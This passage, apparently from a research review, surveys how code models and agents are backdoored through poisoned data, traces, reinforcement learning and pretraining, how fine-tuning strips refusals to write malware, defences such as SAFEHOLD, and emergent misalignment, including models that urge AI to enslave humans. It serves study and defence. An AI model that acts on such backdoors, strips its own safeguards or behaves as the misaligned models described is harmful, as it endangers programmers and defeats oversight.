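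BEEAR searches a model's internal activity for the shift a trigger causes and trains the model against that shift, but it did little better. A style trigger causes hardly any such shift, because code in one style looks much like code in another. Tran and colleagues write that the attack's success rate stayed above 80% for every weakness, though their figure for SQL injection is 57.8%.

Only SVEN, which steers a model with a specially trained prefix, cut the success rate sharply, to about 20%, but largely by breaking the code. The share of completions that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

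The attack worked on other models too. The average gap between prompts with and without the trigger was 60 percentage points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 62.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models also wrote a short reasoning step before the code. The attack's set-up hides this step from the programmer, but someone who read the raw output might find the backdoor through it.

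### Ratings, recordings and rewards

Someone who can't publish a model or edit a training set may still be able to rate answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker prompted the model to give sometimes a good answer and sometimes a bad one, then approved the bad ones. After preference training on those ratings, the model gave such answers more often, even to people who had never used the attacker's prompts. In one test, the attack made the model more likely to write code with an exploitable flaw. This isn't strictly a backdoor because it has no trigger, so anyone who uses the updated model may get the insecure code.

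Developers also train agents on traces, which are recordings of an agent's earlier work. A trace contains the request, each command or tool call, and the result. An attacker who can alter traces can therefore teach an agent what to do, as well as what to write, when it meets a trigger. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how the company's AI research team planted backdoors in agents through this kind of training. Such backdoors take few poisoned examples. The agents still succeed at ordinary customer-service and web-browsing tasks, so their task scores don't reveal the backdoor.

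Reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much stronger, even if the developer's own training is clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. Right after this fine-tuning, the models called the tool in at most 0.2% of cases. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate was 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on new ones.

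This happened because the attacker's tool always gave the right answer. If a model calls the tool once in 1,000 attempts, a training run with 100,000 attempts contains about 100 calls. Nearly all of them earn the reward, while the model's own attempts often fail. Training then reinforces the calls, which become more common and earn more reward. The rising score looks like progress to the developer. Zhang also found that the tool's answers during training could leave the model with preferences, such as for a brand, that remained when it no longer called the tool.

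The attacker has to keep the tool running while the developer trains the model, and the model has to be able to reach it. Training agents without access to outside services should therefore block this attack. Checking the model only before reinforcement learning would not block it, because a rate of 0.2% or less is easy to miss.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) write in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can also lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

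### A command planted before the agent exists

The studies of public code up to 2024 left open whether a backdoor would survive the later stages of modern training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, using clean data at every later stage.

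The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the attack does at any time by editing the script, without poisoning the model again.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. People who work at that company routinely type such paths, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the agent is in use. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the finished agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts.

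| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

Repeated attempts inflate the figures, as they did for the earlier measure of at least one insecure suggestion in ten. Over 32 attempts, an average success rate of 7.9% per attempt could be enough to produce the 92.7%, and 0.35% could produce the 10.5%, so the 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent obeys the trigger nine times out of ten. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is a fair test because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

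Later training barely weakened the stronger backdoor. The largest model's rate with the file path was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format agents use to give commands. A developer who tested it then could easily conclude that it had no backdoor.

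Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. For the largest model with the file path trigger, the success rates were 92.7% with documents and 3.2% with conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in later training overwrite a learned conversational pattern more easily than a learned belief. The backdoor also worked equally well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

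Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and models trained without poison never produced it. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

This attack does harm only if the agent runs the command, so a developer can stop it there. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting the agent's access, running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures do much less against the attack in *Poison with Style*, because writing a function is what the programmer asked for. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command and leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to write vulnerabilities tailored to each project, which would be harder to block.

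### Counting the poison

The smallest number of examples comes from a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to do this reliably, and the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She had first taught a model to switch JavaScript conventions even when the user told it not to.

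ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that 250 documents can open a backdoor in a language model. This is the best-known figure, and it comes from a study by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easy to teach and measure but has nothing to do with code.

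| Source | Poisoned examples | Share of the training data | What the model learned | Success with the trigger | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear, via Digital Trends | 10 | – | Write insecure code | "Reliably", with no rate | Single demonstration |
| Hossen and colleagues | 81 | 0.5% | Add malicious code to an answer | 76–86% | Preprint |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.00016% for the largest model | Produce gibberish | Worked at every model size | Preprint |
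| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Run a harmful command | 1.4% in 32 attempts | Preprint, one training run |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | Run a harmful command | 20.0% in 32 attempts | Preprint, same run as used for the comparison |
| Tran and colleagues | About 6,800–16,400 per weakness | 50% of the second round | Write insecure code in one formatting style | 67–95% on synthetic tests | Peer-reviewed |

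An attack that used ten examples is not necessarily better than one that used 81, because the experiments had different conditions. Tran and colleagues' attacker runs the training and has no reason to limit the number of poisoned examples. Paxton-Fear also controlled the fine-tuning, and no later training diluted what the model had learned. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poison had to survive 100 billion tokens of pretraining and three later stages of clean training. Some counts may also include repeated copies of the same example, as TrojanPuzzle's did.

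Comparing 250 documents with 2,500 is more informative, because both numbers concern pretraining. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, yet the model produced the harmful command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. At a poisoning rate twenty times higher, 0.01%, the result fell to 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. A few hundred documents can plant some kind of backdoor, but there is no evidence yet that so few would make a finished coding agent regularly run an attacker's command. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger below 0.1%, so the minimum poisoning rate it needs is unknown.

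An attacker who can alter a finished model's weights may need no examples. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers used a technique called Lazarus to plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Hossen and colleagues' 81 examples made up 0.5% of a set of about 16,200. With a set 100 times as large, an attacker would have to supply 8,100 examples if the attack needs a fixed share of the data. If it needs only a fixed number, 81 would still be enough, or 0.005% of the larger set.

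A larger dataset protects the developer only if a backdoor depends on the share of poisoned examples in the data, because an attacker with limited time can't add enough to maintain that share. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset may increase the danger, since a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up the attacker's pages.

A filter also has to remove far more of the poison under the second rule. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a collection of 10 million. If the attack needs 0.1% of the data, it needs 10,000 documents and fails even without a filter. If it needs 250 documents regardless of the collection's size, a filter has to remove more than 90% of the poison, or more than 95% if the attacker doubles the supply to 5,000.

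Which rule applies depends largely on how common the trigger is in clean data. Let $k$ be the number of poisoned examples, $N$ the number of clean ones, and $c$ the share of clean examples that have the same trigger and reach the same choice. The poisoned share of the examples with that trigger is then

$$q=\frac{k}{k+cN}$$

Training moves the model's probability of the bad answer towards $q$, as with the secure and insecure lines of the lender's program. A made-up trigger phrase never occurs in clean data, so $c=0$ and $q=1$ however large $N$ becomes. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor needs a constant number of examples.

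If the trigger is an ordinary feature that also appears in clean examples, the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the clean data. Suppose one in 1,000 clean examples has a certain formatting style and reaches a database call. With 1 million clean examples, 1,000 contain the trigger, and 250 poisoned ones give $q=20\%$. With 100 million, 100,000 contain it, and the same 250 give 0.25%. The attacker would need 25,000 to get back to 20%. Someone who tried to plant a style trigger by publishing files would face this problem, which Tran and colleagues avoided by controlling the training themselves.

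The formula gives only the value that training moves the model towards. Even when $q=1$, a handful of examples may not move it far enough, and later clean training can move it back. A backdoor therefore still needs a minimum number of examples, which depends on the payload, the number of passes through the data and everything the developer does afterwards.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

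Most of the recent evidence suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack became more successful with each increase in model size, for both triggers. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the models differed mainly in size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise, but this was a single demonstration and is weak evidence.

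The broadest comparison is the peer-reviewed *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025), which covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from the same small share of poisoned data. Google's Gemma-2 family was an exception, so something other than size must also matter, perhaps how a family is trained.

Souly and colleagues found about the same success at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but they gave their larger models more clean data, as developers normally do. Hu and colleagues held the data constant, so their results would show only the effect of size. Both results could hold if larger models learn from fewer examples and additional clean data weakens the poison somewhat, because the two effects could cancel out in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

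Among the older completion models, some attacks worked better on larger models and others worked worse. Tran and colleagues' results don't settle how size affects vulnerability, since the models they compared came from different families and the one with 70 billion parameters was about as vulnerable as the one with 14 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest commercial models, but this is a long extrapolation from their own largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Testing it would require deliberately poisoning a full-scale pretraining run.

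## How fine-tuning removes a model's refusal to write malware, and how providers try to keep it

Backdoors harm programmers who asked for ordinary code, but someone who wants malware only needs a model that will write it on request. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can undo most of that training.

### How a model learns to refuse

A provider collects requests for things like ransomware, pairs each with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. This training minimises the same next-token loss as other instruction tuning, so it makes a refusal the most likely answer to such requests. The provider also needs to include harmless requests with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse those too.

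Preference training usually follows. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main versions. In the original version, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Constitutional AI replaces some of the human ratings with a model's own critiques, based on a written list of principles. Direct Preference Optimization trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate rating model. Later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that any of these methods produce.

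Code is a difficult subject for this training because attackers and defenders often need the same program. Before the small lender opens its loan website, it may want a tool that sends thousands of requests a second to test whether the site can handle the load. An attacker could use the same code to overwhelm someone else's site. A provider can keep the model from helping attackers by training it to refuse to write such tools, but this also gets in the lender's way.

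A model that refuses to discuss a harmful subject may also still write the code for it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that 13 coding models refused nearly all harmful questions but far fewer requests to write matching programs. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers haven't published their tests, so nobody else can check these figures yet.

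### RMCBench and MalwareBench

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built *RMCBench* to test whether models refuse to write malicious code. They collected 392 malware-related GitHub repositories, had ChatGPT summarise what the code did, and checked the summaries by hand. Of the test's 473 prompts, 282 describe a program in words, and 191 supply malicious code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language.

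The 11 models tested refused 28.71% of the prompts on average. They refused 40.36% of text-only requests but only 11.52% of those that included code. GPT-4 refused 35.73% overall, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters refused the most, at 48.84%. All these models are now old, and the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

The models refused 60.80% of requests that contained an openly malicious term, but 28.43% of those that only described what the program should do. This matters for dual use because a legitimate user would often write the same plain description, so training a model to refuse more of them risks more over-refusal. Part of the difference may come from the programs requested, since Chen and colleagues sorted 182 descriptions into two groups by vocabulary and did not word every request both ways.

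*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark, MalwareBench. Experts wrote 320 malicious requests, and the researchers used 11 known methods of getting past refusals to produce 3,520 altered versions. They tested 29 models, most from 2024 or earlier. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the altered ones.

These refusal rates depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Li and colleagues used three language models as judges. In the main results, the average refusal rate was 45.05% according to GPT-4o, 63.20% according to GPT-4o-mini and 40.68% according to Llama 3.3. For DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, GPT-4o-mini counted twice as many refusals as GPT-4o did. The researchers also had three experts label 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on whether an answer was a refusal 89.67% of the time,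 and GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were answers that it labelled as refusals but the experts did not.

A model can also have a high refusal rate because it is too weak to answer. The smallest model tested, the 350-million-parameter CodeGen, only completes code, yet 54.57% of its responses counted as refusals, averaged over the judges. Its answers scored 0.57 on a quality scale that runs up to 4. Li and colleagues call this kind of refusal passive defence. It may partly explain why the specialised code models, many of them small and old, refused 70.56% of the plain requests, compared with 51.19% for the general-purpose models.

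Young and Moody reviewed 13 such collections, including these two, and found that none reported a standard measure of agreement among several raters on its refusal labels. The collections also range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and differ in what they count as malware. Refusal rates from different collections are therefore not comparable. As with rates of insecure code, it is safer to compare a model before and after fine-tuning within one study.

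### What 300 harmful examples do

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on prompts from RMCBench, MalwareBench and HarmBench, which are all collections of harmful requests. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data.

Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 52.03% to 95.08%. The effect was largest where the original model refused most. On the RMCBench prompts, the ASR rose from 25.84% to 97.19% for Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, and from 82.02% to 91.57% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

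The training examples in this experiment were general harmful requests, not specifically about code. To see whether the subject mattered, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder on two sets of 300 harmful coding examples. The general set produced higher ASRs on all three tests, from 91.63% to 98.48%. A provider therefore can't assume that only uploads about hacking threaten a model's refusal to write malware. But the comparison covers only one model and one general set, and the sets may differ in other ways, such as how directly their answers comply.

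After harmful fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Tian and colleagues recorded the activity of three models at the last token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart from that activity alone. They measured the probe's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the later layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning, even though the same models complied with at least 96.97% of the HarmBench requests.

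The probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model used it to decide whether to refuse. The researchers trained a new probe for each version of the model, so the information could also have changed form between versions. Harmful and harmless requests may also differ in vocabulary, and a probe could detect that difference.

In the third experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on one of the coding sets. They then measured how likely the model was to begin its answer to each of 110 HarmBench requests with a refusal, and read the rest of each answer.

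| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Went on to give harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the top group, more than two thirds of the answers ended in harmful content. A provider that checked only the first few words of each answer would think this model was much safer than it was.

The general harmful examples seem to have acted differently. After training on them, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model, to between 0.03 and 0.07, whereas another set of examples left the opening in place but not the rest of the refusal. The contrast is tentative because the researchers measured the two effects on different requests, but a defence would have to deal with both.

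### Security training with a legitimate purpose

A company that fine-tunes a model on security data to help its analysts might accidentally weaken the model's safeguards. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) built a dataset of 54,928 requests and answers about computer security, 35% of them about malware. They deliberately mixed harmless teaching material with malicious content, including harmful code. They then fine-tuned seven open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, with ten passes through the data.

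Fine-tuning improved the models' knowledge of security. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 88.50% of 10,000 security questions correctly, up from 71.25%. But every model became less safe in all ten categories of a standard list of risks to applications built on language models. Resistance to prompt injection, in which text given to a model overrides its instructions, fell the most. On a scale from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure), the same Llama model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

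This test doesn't measure refusal to write malware directly. It also can't separate the effect of the malicious examples from that of long training on a narrow subject, and ElZemity and colleagues don't resolve that question. Other evidence on harmless data is mixed. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) found that harmless examples alone did little damage to refusals in the three tasks tested. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) cites studies in which fine-tuning made models less safe even without malicious data.

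### Defences before fine-tuning

Providers can screen the examples that customers upload, but screening only for malware would miss the general examples that did the most damage to Qwen2.5-Coder. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a model's refusals even when it trains on harmful data.

One approach is to strengthen the model before any customer touches it. Vaccine starts from an observation about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on partly harmful data, its embeddings of the original safety examples moved, and they moved further as the harmful share grew. Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its embeddings:

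$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L_{\text{safe}}(w,\epsilon)$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, $w$ is the model's weights and $\epsilon$ is a shift added to the embeddings. At each step, the method finds the shift of size at most $\rho$ that damages the refusals most, then adjusts the weights to withstand it. This cut the harmfulness score after fine-tuning by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training.

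Booster works on the weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalise the model for learning quickly from it:

$$\min_{w}\ f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The first term, $f$, is the loss on the safety examples, and $h$ is the loss on a set of harmful ones. The bracket measures how much a simulated step of size $\alpha$ reduces the harmful loss, and $\lambda$ scales this reduction. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is $0.5\lambda$, and if it lowers the loss only to 1.9, the penalty is $0.1\lambda$. Safety training therefore favours weights from which harmful fine-tuning reduces the harmful loss slowly. Booster reduced the average harmfulness score by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine.

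The provider applies either method only once, however many customers later fine-tune the model. Akram and colleagues combined the two methods. The combination produced the least harmful text, but Booster alone kept the most explicit refusals, at 50%. They tested only ten prompts, with one training run for each setting, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Defences during and after fine-tuning

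A provider that runs the fine-tuning can also change how the model is trained. LISA alternates between training on the customer's examples and training on safety examples. SBR keeps the model's internal activity just before the output close to the original model's.

Safe LoRA changes the small matrices that LoRA adds. In selected layers, it projects them onto the directions in weight space associated with the model's safety training, which removes the part of the update that points elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on purely malicious data with Safe LoRA stays about as safe as the original. Tian and colleagues classify the method as a defence during fine-tuning, while the Booster paper classifies it as a repair afterwards.

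*SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs a model after fine-tuning by merging selected layers with safety-trained weights. It merged 28 to 34 layers in tests on school mathematics and medical questions. A repaired Llama 3.1 model solved 78.50% of the mathematics problems, more than the fine-tuned model without the repair, and gave less harmful output than the original model. Another method, Buffer-and-Reinforce (BAR), buffers harmful changes during fine-tuning and adds a separately trained refusal module afterwards.

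### How SAFEHOLD works

Tian and colleagues' defence, SAFEHOLD, also acts during fine-tuning. It trains on the customer's examples as usual, but adds two loss terms that pull the model back towards refusing.

Before training, the provider picks eight harmful requests, called probes, and one short refusal as the answer to all of them. Tian and colleagues drew the probes at random from the first 30 entries of AdvBench, a public collection, and used the same eight for every model. The provider then records the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each probe.

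The anchoring term compares those recorded probabilities with the current ones:

$$L_{\text{anc}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

For probe $i$, $q_i(v)$ is the original model's probability that the answer starts with token $v$, and $p_i(v)$ is the current model's. The sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

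The refusal-path term covers the whole refusal, including the part after the first token:

$$L_{\text{path}}=-\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(y_c\mid s_i,y_{<c})$$

Here $s_i$ is the probe, $y_c$ is token $c$ of the refusal, and $K$ is the refusal's length in tokens. The term is small when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability, given the tokens before it.

Each update minimises the sum of the three losses:

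$$L=L_{\text{data}}+0.6\,L_{\text{anc}}+1.0\,L_{\text{path}}$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's example. Training changes only the LoRA matrices, and the finished model runs like any other.

To illustrate the effect with a simplified case, suppose there is one probe, the answer can start only with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal is three tokens long. The original model gives each refusal token a probability of 0.9. It gives the tokens of the customer's harmful example a typical probability of 0.2, so $L_{\text{data}}=-\ln 0.2\approx1.61$.

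Ordinary fine-tuning might raise that typical probability to 0.7 and so reduce $L_{\text{data}}$ to 0.36. Suppose the model also becomes compliant on the probe, so that the three refusal tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The anchoring term is then

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx1.76$$

and the refusal-path term is $-(\ln0.1+\ln0.3+\ln0.7)/3\approx1.29$.

| Model | Customer's example | Anchoring | Refusal path | Joint loss |
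|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.61 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Learns the example and complies with the probe | 0.36 | 1.76 | 1.29 | 2.70 |
| Learns the example and still refuses the probe | 0.36 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Only the first column counts in ordinary fine-tuning, so both changed models look equally good, but under SAFEHOLD the compliant model is worse than the original.

The joint loss is lowest when the model has learned the harmful example and refuses the probe. It does not directly penalize compliance with requests other than the eight probes, so the protection depends on refusals spreading from the probes to those requests, much as compliance spread from general harmful examples to malware.

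### How it compares with its rivals

Tian and colleagues tested SAFEHOLD against five other defences, with the same 300 general harmful examples. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Defence | When it acts | ASR | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before harmful fine-tuning | – | 52.03% | 41.95% |
| None, after harmful fine-tuning | – | 95.08% | 38.17% |
| Vaccine | Before | 93.92% | 35.12% |
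| SafeMERGE | After | 82.75% | 34.51% |
| SBR | During | 73.06% | 36.83% |
| BAR | During and after | 49.82% | 33.42% |
| LISA | During | 47.37% | 34.76% |
| SAFEHOLD | During | 23.05% | 48.41% |

SAFEHOLD had the lowest or joint-lowest ASR of the six defences on every combination of model and test. On average, it left the models less compliant than they had been before the attack, so the eight probes seem to have taught them new refusals. Results varied a lot between models, with Qwen2.5-Coder complying with 9.55% of the RMCBench prompts and Mistral with 44.94%.

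Vaccine gave almost no protection here, but this test was much harder than the one it was built for. Its developers assumed that only part of a customer's data would be harmful, whereas here all of it was. *SafeMERGE* had also reported its results under different conditions, for models fine-tuned on mathematics and medicine. Tian and colleagues implemented the rival methods themselves, and other teams might have tuned them better.

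Both added terms mattered. Anchoring alone gave an average attack success rate of 71.91%, and the refusal path alone gave 43.34%. Anchoring with only the first token of the refusal gave 61.68%, which fits the earlier finding that a model can open its answer with a refusal and then comply.

SAFEHOLD's over-refusal rate was 2.73%, compared with 5.46% for BAR, the best of the rivals, and 4.34% for the original models. Strangely, undefended models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so about 95% of the time but refused 58.95% of harmless requests. Until someone explains this, the over-refusal figures are weaker evidence than the ASRs.

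The HumanEval gains are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 solved 37.20% of the problems originally and 50.00% after fine-tuning with SAFEHOLD, although general harmful examples and refusals don't teach programming. The training may have changed how the model formats its answers, which can affect whether they pass the tests. Mistral originally solved only 7.32%, and after treatment with Vaccine, LISA or SafeMERGE, it repeated itself endlessly and solved none. Unusable answers count as failed attacks, so part of LISA's apparent safety on Mistral may come from the model's inability to produce usable answers.

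### Limits of the SAFEHOLD results

The largest of the five models has 8 billion parameters, and all date from 2023 or 2024. Tian and colleagues list larger and closed models as future work.

One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged every answer. The researchers' manual check supports its verdicts, but MalwareBench's three judges differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. A second judge from another company would have shown how much of SAFEHOLD's lead depends on the choice of judge.

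The defence also depends on its settings. In the paper, halving the weight on the refusal path from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the average attack success rate from 23.05% to about 49%, and doubling it to 2.0 raises the rate to about 38%. The second increase is surprising, because more training on refusals would be expected to make a model comply less often. A provider would probably have to search for good weights again for each new model, and a search that uses the test prompts would overstate how well the defence works.

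The main results come only from general harmful examples. The researchers used the two coding sets to show the damage, but did not report how SAFEHOLD performs against them. An attacker who wants malware would likely choose these sets, and fine-tuning on one of them led to the answers that began as refusals and then complied.

A provider also needs to know how well a model trained with the two extra terms learns an honest customer's harmless task. The HumanEval results show that the models can still program after harmful training, but they don't measure this. Every update also has to process the eight probes along with the customer's example, so the provider needs more computation for each customer.

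### Why none of this binds someone who holds the weights

SAFEHOLD works because the customer controls only the training examples. The provider chooses the loss, runs the updates and gives the customer access to the fine-tuned model. LISA, Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and BAR also depend on this arrangement.

Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it on their own machine in the ordinary way, leaving out the defences. ElZemity and colleagues point out that there is no public oversight of fine-tuning on private machines. They fine-tuned each of their models in under two days with a single data-centre graphics card. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also share it with people who can't train one themselves.

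Vaccine and Booster are the only methods here that could still have an effect, because they change the weights before release. But someone who holds the weights can choose the data, train for longer and try again whenever the model refuses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two similar defences, TAR and RepNoise, have failed against some attacks, and argue for more research on such defences.

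Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals without any training. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues suppressed refusals by altering Qwen2.5-Coder's internal activity while it answered, without changing its weights. The attack success rate on 30 harmful requests rose from about 10% to 63%.

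## What training on insecure code does to behaviour outside coding

A model that learns to leave security holes in ordinary programs may start giving hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, can occur without harmful requests in the training data, whereas the experiments that removed refusals used harmful requests.

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported and named the effect in February 2025. *Nature* later published the study under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In this line of research, an answer counts as misaligned if it shows ill will towards people or encourages something harmful or illegal.

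### Six thousand answers with an undisclosed flaw

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a plain request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with a code-only answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers took the code from *Sleeper Agents*, removed comments and checked variable names so that nothing in the text revealed the flaws.

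The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Averaged over ten training runs, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and calls for AI to enslave humans. One answer from the Qwen model described an imaginary dinner party for Marie Curie, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and ended with a plan to poison them. Most answers from both fine-tuned models were harmless.

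GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which follows the same procedure, leaves out refusals and answers that are only code. Excluding code matters because a model trained only on code often replies to a question about boredom with a program.

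### What the controls rule out

One control model, fine-tuned on the same requests with secure answers, gave no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers containing only code is therefore not enough to cause misalignment.

Another model was trained on the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It showed no misalignment in the main tests either. Since the code was identical, the code alone can't be the cause. This result also counts against a referee's suspicion, recorded in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, that words such as "exploit" and "kill" in the code were responsible. Neither word appears in the dataset.

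Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention behind the code matters. The same referee objected that the stated reason might just be a strong cue for harmless behaviour, and later evidence partly supports this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version and found significant misalignment when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. The model had still learned the bad behaviour, although the stated reason had kept it out of ordinary conversations.

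The third control was trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model, yet its other answers were better aligned, so a loss of refusals doesn't explain the effect. The referee thought the finding unsurprising, because earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which narrow training could easily disturb. I think Betley and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the eight questions are harmless and a loss of refusals alone doesn't explain why a model would answer them with threats.

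They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Tennant, Timm and colleagues got a similar result in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations* by training on 3,000 insecure examples with one tag and 3,000 secure examples with another.

The effect does not seem to depend on fine-tuning reversing a model's safety training, because it also appears in models that had none. Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained, although they tested it with prompts that resembled the training code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported stronger evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

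### Replications and weak effects

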